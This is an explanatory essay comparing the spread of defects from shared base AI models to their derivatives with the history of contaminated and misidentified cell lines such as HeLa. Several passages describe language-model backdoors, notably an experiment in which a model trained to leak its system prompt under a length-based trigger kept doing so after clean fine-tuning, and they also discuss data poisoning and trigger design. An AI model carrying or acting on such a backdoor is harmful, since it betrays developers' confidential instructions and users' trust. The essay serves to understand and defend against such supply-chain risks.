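# How hidden defects in shared base models spread to their derivatives, and what contaminated cell lines teach about it

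## What are base models, derivatives and cell lines, and why compare them?

A base model is an AI model that a developer has trained from scratch on a large corpus and released for others to build on. Most open AI models are derivatives, made by altering a base model's parameters or by training another model to imitate it. A cell line is a population of cells, descended from one donor sample, that laboratories can grow and share indefinitely. Biologists have worked with continuous human cell lines since 1951 and have known since the 1960s that some are mislabeled. Users in both fields depend on material that other people made and passed on, and a defect in it can reach users who don't know it is there.

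In 2017 a research group reported in *PLOS One* that an RNA molecule slows the growth of liver cancer cells. The group used a line named L02 as normal liver cells and a line named SMMC7721 as liver cancer cells. The journal's editors retracted the study in January 2026. According to their notice, *Retraction* (2026), both lines derive from HeLa, a line that began with the cervical tumour of a patient named Henrietta Lacks, so any comparison between the two was between HeLa cells and other HeLa cells. The corresponding author told the journal that the group had not known of the problem and had not run the usual DNA identity test. The editors also raised other concerns, including missing data, and the author stands by the findings.

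A company might download a language model and fine-tune it on its own clean data to sort news stories by topic. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested a similar case. The researchers first trained a model to disclose its system prompt (the developer's instructions, placed before the user's text) whenever the input met a condition on its length. They then fine-tuned that model on AG News, a standard collection of labelled news articles. The model still leaked its prompt on about 40% of the inputs that met the condition. It scored 91.55% on the news task, against 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so a company that checked only how well its model sorts news would have no reason to suspect a problem.

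The laboratory could have caught its error with a cheap, standard test. The company has no comparable test. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of security threats, found no standard protocol for verifying the integrity of models across the platforms that distribute them.

### How developers train a base model

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts from random weights. The developer feeds in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Over the whole corpus, training lowers the quantity

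L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where θ stands for all the weights together and x_t for the token at position t.

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents this work for a family of fully open models. The developers pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued with 100 billion tokens of more specialised data, and then used 50 or 100 billion tokens to train the models to handle long inputs. Finally, they trained the resulting base models to follow instructions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts this last stage at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. Such a small share gives some reason to expect that much of a base model survives later training, although token counts do not measure how much behaviour changes.

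"Foundation model" means nearly the same as "base model". Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* and warned that every adapted model inherits the defects of the foundation model under it. They presented this as a consequence of how people build such systems, and had not measured it. Whether it is true of every adapted model needs testing.

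### How derivatives are made

Developers have five common ways to make one model from another. Four of them carry the parent's weights forward.

Full fine-tuning starts with the parent's weights and continues training on a new, usually much smaller set of examples, which can change any of the weights.

A low-rank adapter is a small correction trained while the parent's weights stay frozen. The adapted model replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 8, the developer trains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. The developer needs to share only B and A, which users load on top of the parent.

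Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision, for instance in 4 bits each instead of 16. The simplest form rounds each weight to the nearest value on a coarser grid, without any training. Hugging Face runs the largest public repository of models, and its *Hub documentation* recommends that publishers offer quantized versions for users with little computing power.

Merging combines the weights of two or more parent models, in the simplest case by averaging them: θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂. The parents normally share a base model, because averaging the weights of unrelated networks seldom works.

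In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs, or the output probabilities, of a teacher model, and the student need not receive any of the teacher's weights. If it receives none, a fault in the teacher can reach it only through what the teacher produces. A student can still pick up a teacher's trait from data that has no visible connection with the trait, which researchers call subliminal learning. If a developer starts from a downloaded base model and trains it on another model's answers, the student descends from the base through its weights and from the other model through imitation.

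The chain of parents behind a derivative is its lineage. Lineages can branch. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes three lines that start from the base OLMo 3 7B: one tuned for explicit reasoning, one tuned for conversation, and one trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base. A lineage can also cross organisations. Hugging Face built Zephyr-7B-β in two steps from a base by the French company Mistral.

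Public records of a model's lineage depend largely on what uploaders declare. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that an uploader can name one or more base models in a metadata field. The site then infers the new model's relation to them, or the uploader specifies it, using one of four labels: finetune, adapter, merge or quantized. There is no label for distillation, so the standard record can omit a distilled model's teacher.

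### Cell lines, passages and cell banks

Most cells taken from a body divide a limited number of times in the laboratory and then stop. Continuous lines, which usually come from tumours or from cells that researchers have transformed, keep dividing, and they divide faster. When the cells fill their vessel, a technician moves some of them to a fresh one. This transfer is called a passage, and a culture's passage number is how many passages it has been through.

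*A Beginner's Guide to Cell Culture* (Weiskirchen, Schröder and colleagues, 2023) describes the passage number as a rough measure of a culture's age, because laboratories differ in how many cells they carry over each time. The number of population doublings is a more exact measure. When a culture grows from N₀ to N₁ cells, its running total of doublings rises by 3.32 × log₁₀(N₁/N₀). Growth from one million cells to eight million, for example, adds three doublings.

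Freezing cells keeps them from changing. *UKCCCR Guidelines for the Use of Cell Lines in Cancer Research*, a British code of practice, tells laboratories to freeze a master bank and a working bank of every line, and to replace the cells in daily use after ten passages or three months, whichever comes first. Public cell banks such as the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) keep frozen stocks for all researchers and test what they distribute. But according to *Chromosomal instability and its effect on cell lines*, laboratories commonly take lines from colleagues without checking their condition, assuming that the cells have kept their properties whatever happened to them before.

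This kind of sharing creates opportunities for cross-contamination. Cells from one culture can enter another through a reused pipette or a shared bottle of medium. If the new cells divide faster, they can replace the original population within a few passages, while the flask still carries its old label.

### Backdoors and poisoned data

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. The trigger may be a rare word, a topic, a switch of language or, as in *MetaBackdoor*, the length of the text. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US standards agency NIST, an effective trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users would run into the behaviour and grow suspicious.

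An attacker can create a backdoor through data poisoning, which means placing harmful examples in the training data so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker chose. An attacker with access to the weights can instead edit a backdoor into them directly. Data poisoning doesn't always create a backdoor, since it can also change how a model behaves on all inputs, without a trigger.

Researchers measure a backdoor's strength by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the hidden behaviour. The 40% in the news-sorting experiment is an attack success rate. It does not measure how often triggered inputs occur in real use, which depends on the attacker.

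This kind of backdoor is in the model's weights, so defenses against malicious software do not stop it. Some older model files can run an attacker's code when a user opens them. The newer SafeTensors format protects against that, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* points out that it does not affect what the model has learned to do.

### Wrong identity, hidden contaminant, drift

"Contaminated" is a loose word in both fields, and it covers faults that call for different tests.

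A misidentified cell line does not come from the donor, tissue or species that its name claims. NCBI's *Authenticated Cell Lines* attributes this to cross-contamination, mislabelling or other laboratory errors. Results from a known false line can be reproducible, but *Cell line authentication* (Souren, Fusenig and colleagues, 2022) calls them meaningless, which is a little too sweeping because some findings may still hold. In the commentary *Crocetin protected human hepatocyte LO2 cell from TGF-β-induced oxygen stress*, Weiskirchen (2022) examined a study of a saffron compound in L02 cells. He judged that its findings on cell growth and cell death could well stand, but that its conclusion about liver disease had no support, and he proposed a new title that named the cells as "LO2/HeLa". The AI counterpart is a model whose card names the wrong parent. The model may work well, but a user who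 hears of a defect in the true parent will not know that the warning applies.

A cell line can be correctly labelled and still carry a hidden contaminant. Mycoplasmas, for example, are bacteria about 0.1 to 0.2 micrometres across, too small to see under an ordinary light microscope. They do not cloud the medium as other bacteria do, and Weiskirchen, Schröder and colleagues report that they often barely slow the culture's growth while disturbing its metabolism and damaging its DNA. An infected liver line will still pass an identity test because its cells are still liver cells. Similarly, a model can contain a backdoor even if its model card was written honestly.

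Even a correctly labeled, uncontaminated cell line can drift, because dividing cells accumulate changes. *The secret lives of cancer cell lines* describes a comparison of 27 vials of the breast cancer line MCF-7, in which only 35% of the variants found in the protein-coding parts of 447 genes were present in every vial. Some lines drift more than others. In *Genomic and phenotypic stability of fusion-driven pediatric sarcoma cell lines*, Kasan, Geyer and colleagues (2025) compared the two most divergent samples of each of several lines and found 380 genes with clearly different activity in HeLa but five in a childhood sarcoma line.

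Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, distinguish backdoors from what they call safety alignment drift, in which further training makes a model depart from its original safety policy on a broad range of inputs, without a trigger. In their tests, entirely harmless training examples could cause this drift.

In both fields, authentication means testing whether a model or cell line matches its label. A match does not show that it is free of defects, or even that two matching samples will behave alike. *Genetic variability in a frozen batch of MCF-7 cells* (Kleensang, Vantangoli and colleagues, 2016) compared cells that laboratories at two universities had each bought from the same ATCC lot. Both sets of cells matched the reference identity profile, but only one multiplied when the researchers added oestrogen. They concluded that most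 of the genetic difference between the two sets was already present when the vials arrived.

In cell culture, contamination can become misidentification. A few HeLa cells in a flask are a contaminant, but once they have overgrown the other cells, the line is misidentified. Souren and colleagues found 216 misidentified lines in manuscripts submitted to one cancer journal. In 186 of these, other cells had completely replaced the original ones, while 16 were mixtures and 14 were accidental hybrids of two kinds of cell. Models have no equivalent of overgrowth, since a backdoor does not multiply inside the weights and replace everything else.

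| Cell culture | AI models | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Line established from a donor | Base model trained from scratch | Well: both are the start of a lineage |
| Passage | Round of further training | Loosely: passaging is meant to change nothing |
| Line from a colleague | Model re-uploaded by a third party | Well |
| Cell bank | Model repository | Partly: banks test identity, repositories rely mostly on declarations |
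| Misidentified line | Model with a false or missing parent | Well |
| Mycoplasma | Backdoor | Partly: both escape routine checks, only one has an author |
| Genetic drift | Change through repeated training | Partly: training has a direction |
| Hybrid line | Merged model | Loosely: merges are deliberate |
| No counterpart | Distillation | Cells do not learn from other cells' outputs |

### Where the comparison holds

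The first of two important differences is intent. Cell contamination was almost always an accident, whereas someone plants a backdoor deliberately and can choose a trigger that the usual tests do not contain. Mycoplasma is hard to see, but nobody designed it to get past a particular assay. The difference is not absolute, because biologists have sometimes deceived each other about their tests. Souren and colleagues found plainly falsified authentication documents in six of 747 manuscripts. Models also inherit ordinary faults that nobody planted, and for those the history of cell-line contamination is a closer guide.

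The other difference is that a file of weights can be copied exactly, while cells change as they divide, which is why the British guidelines limit the number of passages. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models respond to varieties of a language, identifies each model it used by a snapshot hash, a code that picks out one exact version of the files, so anyone can fetch the same version later. Exact copying also preserves any backdoor, so a defect found in one copy is present in every identical copy. A cell bank can't assume that a defect found in one vial is present in the others.

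Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) have already applied ideas from biology to model descent. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, they treated the metadata of 1.86 million models as if it were DNA and measured the resemblance between relatives. Models in the same family resembled each other, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than parent and child. Simple asexual descent would not produce that pattern, which they attribute to fast changes in a common direction. The traits they compared were licences, languages and task labels, so the result leaves open whether behaviour passes down in the same way.

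The cell-line record is most useful as a source of hypotheses about how people behave, though each is a guess until someone checks it against models. Laboratories took cell lines from colleagues without checking them, so errors about parentage may accumulate wherever users download models from third parties instead of the original publisher. Infected cultures passed identity tests, so a reliable test of a model's descent could falsely reassure users about backdoors. The group behind the L02 study was able to publish without an identity test, which raises the question of who has a reason to pay for testing a base model when the harm falls on those who build on it.

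Contaminated cell lines cannot be used to estimate how often derived models inherit a defect. HeLa spread because its cells outgrew others, whereas a backdoor persists or fades depending on how later training changes the weights. Inheritance rates have to be measured in experiments on models, and a single experiment supports only limited conclusions. The 40% reported in *MetaBackdoor* is for one backdoor and one follow-on task, and a different trigger or longer fine-tuning might have given a different figure.

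## How did false cell lines arise, spread and escape notice?

Most false cell lines began with an ordinary handling mistake. Besides pipettes and shared medium, Weiskirchen and colleagues warn about airborne droplets and conditioned medium (liquid from one culture used to feed another, which may still contain living cells). *The history, landscape, and outlook of human cell line authentication and security* (Harbut, Makris and colleagues, 2024) also lists mislabelled cultures and general disorganisation as causes. A mislabelled culture is false immediately, but stray cells in a correctly labelled flask produce a false line only if their descendants displace the original cells, which takes weeks.

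### How one cell in a million can replace a culture

Suppose that one foreign cell enters a flask of a million. The foreign cells double every 24 hours and the original cells every 48. These doubling times are illustrative, although 24 hours is also the figure for HeLa in *Addressing Ancestral Underrepresentation in Oncobiology*. After t days, the ratio of foreign to original cells is

R(t) = 10⁻⁶ × 2^t / 2^(t/2) = 10⁻⁶ × 2^(t/2).

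Foreign cells equal the original cells in number when 2^(t/2) = 1,000,000, so t = 2 × log₂(1,000,000), or about 40 days. They make up 99% of the culture at about 53 days, when they outnumber the original cells 99 to 1.

| Day | Foreign share of the culture |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 20 | 0.1% |
| 27 | 1% |
| 34 | 12% |
| 40 | 51% |
| 47 | 92% |
| 53 | 99% |

Regular passaging does not stop the takeover. If a technician keeps a quarter of the cells every four days, each passage returns the original cells to a million, because they quadruple in between. The foreign cells multiply by sixteen in the same time, so they still grow fourfold from one passage to the next, and after ten passages there are about a million of them too. Luck matters only at the start. If the technician passages the culture straight after the accident, a lone foreign cell has a 75% chance of being discarded. Four days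 later it has become sixteen cells, and the chance of discarding all of them is about 1%.

The difference in growth rates matters more than the number of foreign cells that enter. If a thousand enter instead of one, they still take 20 days to equal the original cells in number. If the original cells double every 30 hours instead of every 48, a single foreign cell's descendants take about 100 days, and if both kinds grow equally fast, they never catch up.

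Lin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Rapid detection of low‐level HeLa cell contamination in cell culture*, deliberately added 1% HeLa cells to three other human lines and could not see the difference under a microscope. An STR profile, the list of repeat lengths at standard DNA sites that laboratories use to identify a human line, did not reveal the HeLa cells either. They put that test's detection limit at about 10% foreign cells. With further passages, HeLa gradually outgrew the original cells.

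In the worked example, the standard identity test would miss the contamination for the first month. Less than two weeks after the contamination became detectable, foreign cells would make up nine-tenths of the culture. A laboratory that rarely tests will usually test a culture before or after this short mixed phase. This may partly explain why, among the false lines that Souren and colleagues found in journal submissions, complete replacements outnumbered mixtures by more than eleven to one.

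Normal cells are especially easy to displace because they stop dividing, after which even a slow-growing tumour cell can take over the flask. To the person tending it, a failing culture of normal cells looks as if it has recovered and become immortal by itself. Morrow recounts in *Seeded by Weeds* that researchers reported dozens of permanent human lines in the years after HeLa, which made such lines seem fairly easy to establish. Only in the 1960s did Leonard Hayflick and colleagues establish that normal human fibroblasts, a common type of connective-tissue cell, can divide only a limited number of times.

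MacLeod, Dirks and colleagues (1999), in *Widespread intraspecies cross-contamination of human tumor cell lines arising at source*, examined five lines that supposedly arose in this way. All five were contaminants. One was ECV304, at the time the most cited human endothelial (blood vessel lining) cell line. According to *A Combination of Species Identification and STR Profiling Identifies Cross-contaminated Cells*, its originators reported in 1990 that it came from an umbilical vein and had already gone through 900 population doublings. The cells actually came from T24, a bladder cancer line.

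### Why contamination at the source is worst

A researcher with a vigorous new culture freezes some of it, names it, publishes a description and sends samples to colleagues. In the early years, laboratories shared cells informally, in thermos flasks wrapped in newspaper, with no standard names and no quarantine (Weiskirchen, 2026, *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*).

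If a recipient contaminates a sample, the originator still has the true line and can send another. But if foreign cells replaced the original ones before the originator froze the first vials, every later copy is false. Two laboratories' copies will then match, and no authentic stock remains to show that both are wrong. *Check your cultures!* (Capes-Davis, Theodosopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reports that many lines were contaminated early, so all later experiments used only the mislabeled contaminant.

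MacLeod and colleagues measured how often originators themselves held false lines. They tested 252 human lines that originators had submitted to the German cell bank DSMZ and five other repositories. Forty-five (18%) were false, and these came from 27 of the 93 originators. They called this a lower limit, partly because they had no samples of many older tumour lines to compare against.

The lines for adenoid cystic carcinoma, a cancer of the salivary glands, show how completely a small field can lose its material. Phuchareon, Ohta and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Profiling Reveals Cross-Contamination and Misidentification*, tested six of the roughly ten lines that existed. No cell bank held them, laboratories had simply exchanged them, and nobody had reported authenticating them until shortly before, when another group matched three of them to HeLa. All six proved false:

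| Line | What the cells were |
|---|---|
| ACC2, ACC3, ACCM | HeLa |
| ACCS | T24 bladder cancer |
| ACCNS | Mouse |
| CAC2 | Rat |

ACC2 was recorded as coming from a 28-year-old woman and ACC3 from a 49-year-old man, and ACCM was recorded as a variant of ACC2 that spread aggressively. A scientist who compared ACC2 with ACCM to learn how this cancer spreads was actually comparing two HeLa cultures. Phuchareon and colleagues obtained ACC2 from two unrelated laboratories, and both samples were HeLa. Using a second supplier gave no protection in this case, though their data cannot show whether the two samples descended from the same false culture or were replaced by HeLa separately.

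Cell lines other than HeLa have also caused contamination. South African researchers had a series of oesophageal cancer lines, known as Hcu, that they believed came from different patients. *Cross-contamination of human cell lines* (Thornley, Veale and colleagues, 1988), a letter to a cancer journal, reported that DNA fingerprinting had shown the surviving lines, with one apparent exception, to be the same cell. It was not HeLa, and was traced to a culture frozen in 1979. The lines agreed with one another because they were copies, so results that seemed to hold across several patients had come from one cell population.

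### The enzyme that exposed HeLa

By the early 1960s, biologists could detect mouse cells in a human culture by examining chromosomes or using immune reactions. These methods were of little use when the contaminating cells were also human. *Apparent HeLa Cell Contamination of Human Heteroploid Cell Lines* (Gartler, 1968) used inherited differences between people instead.

His main marker was glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase (G6PD), an enzyme that cells use to process sugar. People inherit slightly different forms of it, which move through a gel at different speeds under an electric current. HeLa has the fast form, type A, which occurred only in African Americans, and in about 30% of them (Nardone, 2006, *Eradication of Cross-Contaminated Cell Lines*). Henrietta Lacks was African American. When Gartler first presented the work at a conference in 1966, he had found type A in 18 supposedly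 independent lines. Even if all 18 donors had been African American, the chance that all of them had type A would be 0.3¹⁸, or about one in 2.6 billion. The lines also all had the same type of a second enzyme, phosphoglucomutase.

Gartler concluded that HeLa had got into the cultures and outgrown the original cells. The lines included some thought to be cancers of the mouth and larynx and others thought to be normal liver, intestine and amnion, according to Lab Manager's *Pseudoscience Is Stripped of Its Mask*. The 1968 paper describes a survey of 20 lines with identical enzyme types, while Souren and colleagues credit it with showing that 19 supposedly independent lines were HeLa. The figures would agree if one of the 20 was HeLa itself.

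The marker was better at ruling HeLa out than at confirming it. *Absence of HeLa cell contamination in 169 cell lines* (1977) covered 192 lines from human tumours. Of these, 169 had the slower type B and so could not be HeLa, though type B did not rule out the many other contaminants. Of the 23 with type A, three came from Black donors and might have inherited it from them. Nelson-Rees and Flandermeyer (1976), in *HeLa cultures defined*, therefore required four signs together: type A G6PD, a particular phosphoglucomutase type, no Y chromosome, and a set of abnormal chromosomes that appears in known HeLa cells. They named eleven more false lines.

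### How many lines are false

The International Cell Line Authentication Committee (ICLAC), a volunteer group of scientists, keeps a public list of known cases, the *Register of Misidentified Cell Lines*. Version 14, released on 15 February 2026, has 608 entries. For 560 of them, no authentic stock is known to exist. HeLa is the contaminant in 145 entries, T-24 (also written T24) in 21 and the melanoma line M14 in 18. Another 73 entries are cells of a different species from the one on the label, and in 84 the contaminant is unknown.

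Capes-Davis and colleagues published a list of 360 lines in 2010, 29% of which were HeLa. HeLa's share has since fallen to 24%, though HeLa entries have grown in number. These figures are not contamination rates. Weiskirchen (2026), in *ICLAC Has Released Version 14 of Its Misidentified Cell Line Register*, points out that the Register can include only errors that testing and publication have revealed, and that the evidence for some entries is limited.

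Measuring how common false lines are requires testing the lines that laboratories use. The best-known attempt is Ye and colleagues' *Genetic profiling reveals an alarming rate of cross-contamination among human cell lines* (2015), which covered 380 samples from 113 sources in China and found that 95 (25%) were misidentified. Most of the errors were in lines that Chinese laboratories had established, where 59 of 69 samples were false. Of those 59, 93% were HeLa or a possible hybrid of HeLa with an unknown line. Among the other 311 samples, the rate was about 12%.

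Souren and colleagues note that the 59 false samples represented only 30 distinct lines, so several laboratories held copies of the same false line. Much of the difference between 12% and 86% could therefore come from contaminated founding stocks that colleagues copied and shared, even if recipients in China were no more careless than those elsewhere.

Two more Chinese surveys followed in 2017, with error rates of 20.5% and 46%. *Investigation of Cross-Contamination and Misidentification of 278 Widely Used Tumor Cell Lines* reported the higher rate, and HeLa accounted for 60 of its 128 false samples. The HeLa samples carried the names of 31 other lines, supposedly from ten kinds of tumour and three kinds of normal tissue. Rates also depend on who sends the samples. The group that ran the 2015 survey found an error rate of 24.1% in 2019, but about 45% among samples from Chinese hospitals.

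New false lines probably still arise. Ralston and Haskayne (2026), in *Cell line authentication: a commercial service provider perspective*, reviewed tests on 1,328 samples of immortal human lines at a British company. They found 4.7% misidentified in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. None of these lines was on the Register, so the cells had probably gone wrong in the laboratories growing them. The customers were mostly in western Europe and had chosen to test. The figures could therefore be too low for laboratories in general, since careful laboratories test more, or too high, since some customers test because they already suspect a problem.

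### Why nobody noticed

Human tumour cells can look much alike. Lin and colleagues warn that when two lines have a similar shape, one can completely replace the other unnoticed. Cells of another species are easier to detect, and for a long time the available methods mainly found those. In MacLeod and colleagues' survey, 42 of the 45 false lines were human cells that had replaced other human cells. This was a larger share than earlier reports had found, and the researchers attributed the difference to better detection.

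Some false lines did produce odd results, but biologists could reasonably explain them because cells change in culture. According to Harbut and colleagues, scientists at first attributed irregularities in the Chang liver line to genetic change, and only later confirmed that the cells were HeLa. ACC3 had no Y chromosome although its supposed donor was a man, but cultured cells often lose the Y chromosome, so its absence was weak evidence that the line was false.

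Doubts about a cell line could last for years, as they did with the Hcu lines. Thornley and colleagues became interested in two of these lines in 1983, when the cells' internal skeleton looked like that of a glandular tumour rather than the flat-celled cancer on the label. A chromosome analysis then suggested that the two lines had a common ancestor, but two other laboratories that routinely did such analyses gave conflicting opinions on that finding. DNA fingerprinting settled the matter only in 1988.

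An STR profile can show that a culture matches HeLa because HeLa's profile is on file, but it can show that a culture came from a particular patient only if someone kept a sample from that patient. The current American standard recommends comparing a new line with both the biopsy and a fresh sample from the donor. Ralston and Haskayne received 32 cultures recently taken from human tissue. Of these, 28 came with nothing to compare them to, and none came with the complete set of reference samples. They add that some widely used lines may have been false from the start, and that nobody will find out unless the contaminant's own profile is available.

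Most laboratories did not test their cell lines. Nardone cites a 2004 survey of 483 people who worked with cell cultures, in which 33% tested their lines for authenticity, 35% got lines from other laboratories instead of a major repository, and 9% were unknowingly using HeLa under another name. Harbut and colleagues think that many laboratory heads did not believe their own laboratory was at risk. That belief was easy to hold because contaminated cultures grew well and gave publishable results. Some false lines also stayed in use long after they were exposed. In 2015, Chinese laboratories were still using KB and WISH, two of the false lines Gartler had identified, under their false identities.

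### What carries over to models

When HeLa accidentally got into a flask of other cells, its faster growth let it replace them. Its popularity gave it more chances to get into flasks, and Nardone attributes the extent of the contamination partly to HeLa's fame, which led laboratories to share it widely. A defect in a base model needs no growth advantage because copying preserves it exactly, so the model's popularity is enough to spread it.

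A defective base model is more dangerous than HeLa in one respect. Gartler concluded that HeLa had replaced each of the contaminated lines he tested through a separate accident, whereas one act of poisoning or one training error can reach every derivative of a base model in which the defect survives developers' changes. There is also no equivalent of the weeks HeLa took to overgrow a culture, when an early test might catch the problem while clean stock remained.

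The distinction between contamination at the source and contamination further along applies well to models. If a third party plants a backdoor in a copy of a model and uploads it again, the developer's original still exists, and a user can compare the two files exactly. If the original release has the backdoor, comparing faithful copies won't reveal it because they all match, as the two samples of ACC2 did. A defect at the source is slightly harder to prove in models than in cells. A stored biopsy from the donor can prove a cell line false decades later, but the only earlier material for a base model is the developer's training data and intermediate versions, which most users never see.

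Developers may also miss defects in models for the same reasons biologists missed false cell lines, though this is a conjecture. A derivative that performs well gives its owner little reason to look further, as with the news-sorting model that leaked its prompt. If it behaves strangely, the developer can blame the latest round of fine-tuning, much as biologists blamed genetic change when Chang liver cells behaved oddly.

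The comparison between false cell lines and defective base models fails in one respect, because changing a model can remove its defect. A laboratory that received a false line had entirely the wrong cells, so its results concerned the wrong tissue whatever it did next. A developer who downloads a defective base model gets one that mostly works, and then changes it. The number of affected derivatives is therefore the total number of derivatives multiplied by the share in which the defect survives.

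## How many models descend from how few base models?

Qwen, a series of open models by the Chinese company Alibaba, has the most derivatives. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 of them on its site. Google's models came next with 82,506. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, so Meta, the developer of Llama, had about 58,000. Hugging Face published *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026) on 30 November. By then Qwen had more than 170,000 derivatives, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That increase fits the pace given in August, 180 to 210 new repositories a day.

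Qwen is a family of models, so a fault in one would not reach all of these derivatives. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba has released more than 460 models under the name. The August count averages about 330 derivatives per released model, though the real spread is surely uneven. Some of the 460 are probably versions of one another, so a fault in an early one could reach several. Alibaba may also have reused training data from one release to the next, which could put the same fault into many Qwen models independently.

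Derivatives of Qwen, Google and Meta models together made up about a tenth of the 2.96 million public models on Hugging Face at the time. The other nine-tenths include original models, derivatives of other bases, and an unknown number of derivatives whose uploaders named no parent. The declared parents therefore show that some families are very large, but they can't show that most open models belong to those families.

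### Why Alibaba counts twice as many

In an emailed statement in August, Alibaba put the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 300,000, about twice Hugging Face's figure. Rai's account of the statement doesn't include a counting method, but the gap has two likely causes.

Alibaba's figure may include derivatives on other sites. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, compares it with the 151,448 derivatives "on Hugging Face alone". Alibaba also runs its own model repository, ModelScope, which Hugging Face's count would not cover.

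The other possible explanation is a looser definition of a derivative. An earlier article, Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, reports that more than 113,000 models used Qwen as a base, while more than 200,000 repositories carried a Qwen tag. If the same ratio held in August 2026, a count by tag would have been roughly 268,000. Looser counting could therefore explain most of the difference, even if no models on other sites were counted.

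| Figure for Qwen | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over 113,000 | Models using Qwen as a base, in Hugging Face's earlier article |
| Over 200,000 | Repositories tagging Qwen, in the same article |
| 151,448 | Derivatives on Hugging Face, August 2026 |
| Over 170,000 | Derivatives on Hugging Face, November 2026 |
| Over 300,000 | Derivatives according to Alibaba, method not given |

Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* uses a stricter count, which includes only derivatives with more than five downloads to leave out fine-tunes that nobody seems to use. Hugging Face's figure is the best of these for estimating how far a defect could spread, because it has a stated scope and comes from the site that holds the records. But it misses every derivative that a company keeps to itself. The news-sorting model in the earlier example would appear in none of these counts unless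 its owner uploaded it.

### Where the downloads go

Most models on the site get little use. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, the August report found that 85.6% of them had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while 1.5% of repositories, or about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Hugging Face (2026) had reported in the spring that the 200 most downloaded models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

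The spring report also said that about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads, which is hard to reconcile with 85.6% a few months later. The site had just over two million models in 2025. If half of those and every model added since were little used, the share would be only about two-thirds. Hugging Face must have changed how it counts downloads or which models it includes.

Totals differ even more between studies. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a manuscript on the concentration of downloads, covers 851,000 models over five years and counts 2.2 billion downloads. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам*, cites Hugging Face statistics that give Qwen alone 2.045 billion in 2026, and Alibaba claims more than 3 billion. Download counts can show which models are popular within one dataset, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many people a defect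 would affect.

The most downloaded models also differ from those that developers build on most. The AI Wire's digest of the August report, *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), notes that none of the 25 most downloaded models was published in 2026 and that 13 dated from 2022. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns text into vectors for search, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. A fault in such a model would do damage mainly through direct use, whereas one in a Qwen base could do more through its descendants, many of which have other names.

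### Repackagers

Unsloth was the third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's August count, after Qwen and Google. It is a community account that publishes versions of other developers' models that are quantized or prepared for fine-tuning. Many of them are versions of Qwen models.

People who run models on their own computers often need them in GGUF, a file format for that purpose. The AI Wire reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen published 54 and other people made the remaining 99.8%. If Hugging Face counted all of these conversions as derivatives, nearly a fifth of Qwen's derivatives were existing models in a different format.

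If an intermediary introduced a fault, it would reach everyone who started from that build, as with a cell line taken from a colleague, but Qwen's own release would be unaffected. Comparing the file with Qwen's original would not reveal the fault, because quantization changes numbers throughout the file. To check for it, a user would have to repeat the conversion from the original and compare the two results, which requires knowing exactly how the intermediary did it.

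Large companies repackage models as well. 华尔街见闻 reports that most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantized, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese models. The chip makers Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new repositories in that period, many of them tuned to the company's own chips. An American company's name on a model is therefore weak evidence about where its weights came from.

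### What a family tree looks like

Laufer and colleagues built family trees from the metadata of 1.86 million models by linking each model to its declared parent. One tree starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. The base has 18 children, of which five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantized versions. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children of their own.

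The other 128 models in the tree must descend from those two fine-tunes. A defect in IBM's base could in principle reach all 146 derivatives. A defect that first appeared in the two fine-tunes could reach 128 of them, or 88%, even if the base was clean, and testing only the base would miss it. But trees vary widely in size and shape, and we can't tell from one example how often most of a tree descends from so few fine-tunes.

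Model cards tend to get shorter from parent to child and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. About a third of the models had no card. The median card was 238 words long, but a few very long ones raised the average to 436. Software now creates some of the repositories too. 凤凰网 reports that in September 2026 about one in seven new repositories on the model-hosting site came from a client that identified itself as an AI agent.

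Licences also drift from restrictive or commercial terms towards permissive ones, sometimes in conflict with the parent's terms. The licence is the item on a model card that developers have a legal reason to pass on correctly. If even licences change, a warning about a defect in the parent is unlikely to reach the fourth generation unless somebody adds it to those models' cards.

In these trees, two fine-tunes of one parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent, at least in their metadata. Finding a fault in one could therefore be a reason to test the parent's other fine-tunes before assuming that the fault came from the base model, because several developers may have made the same change, for instance by training on the same popular dataset.

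### Missing and false parents

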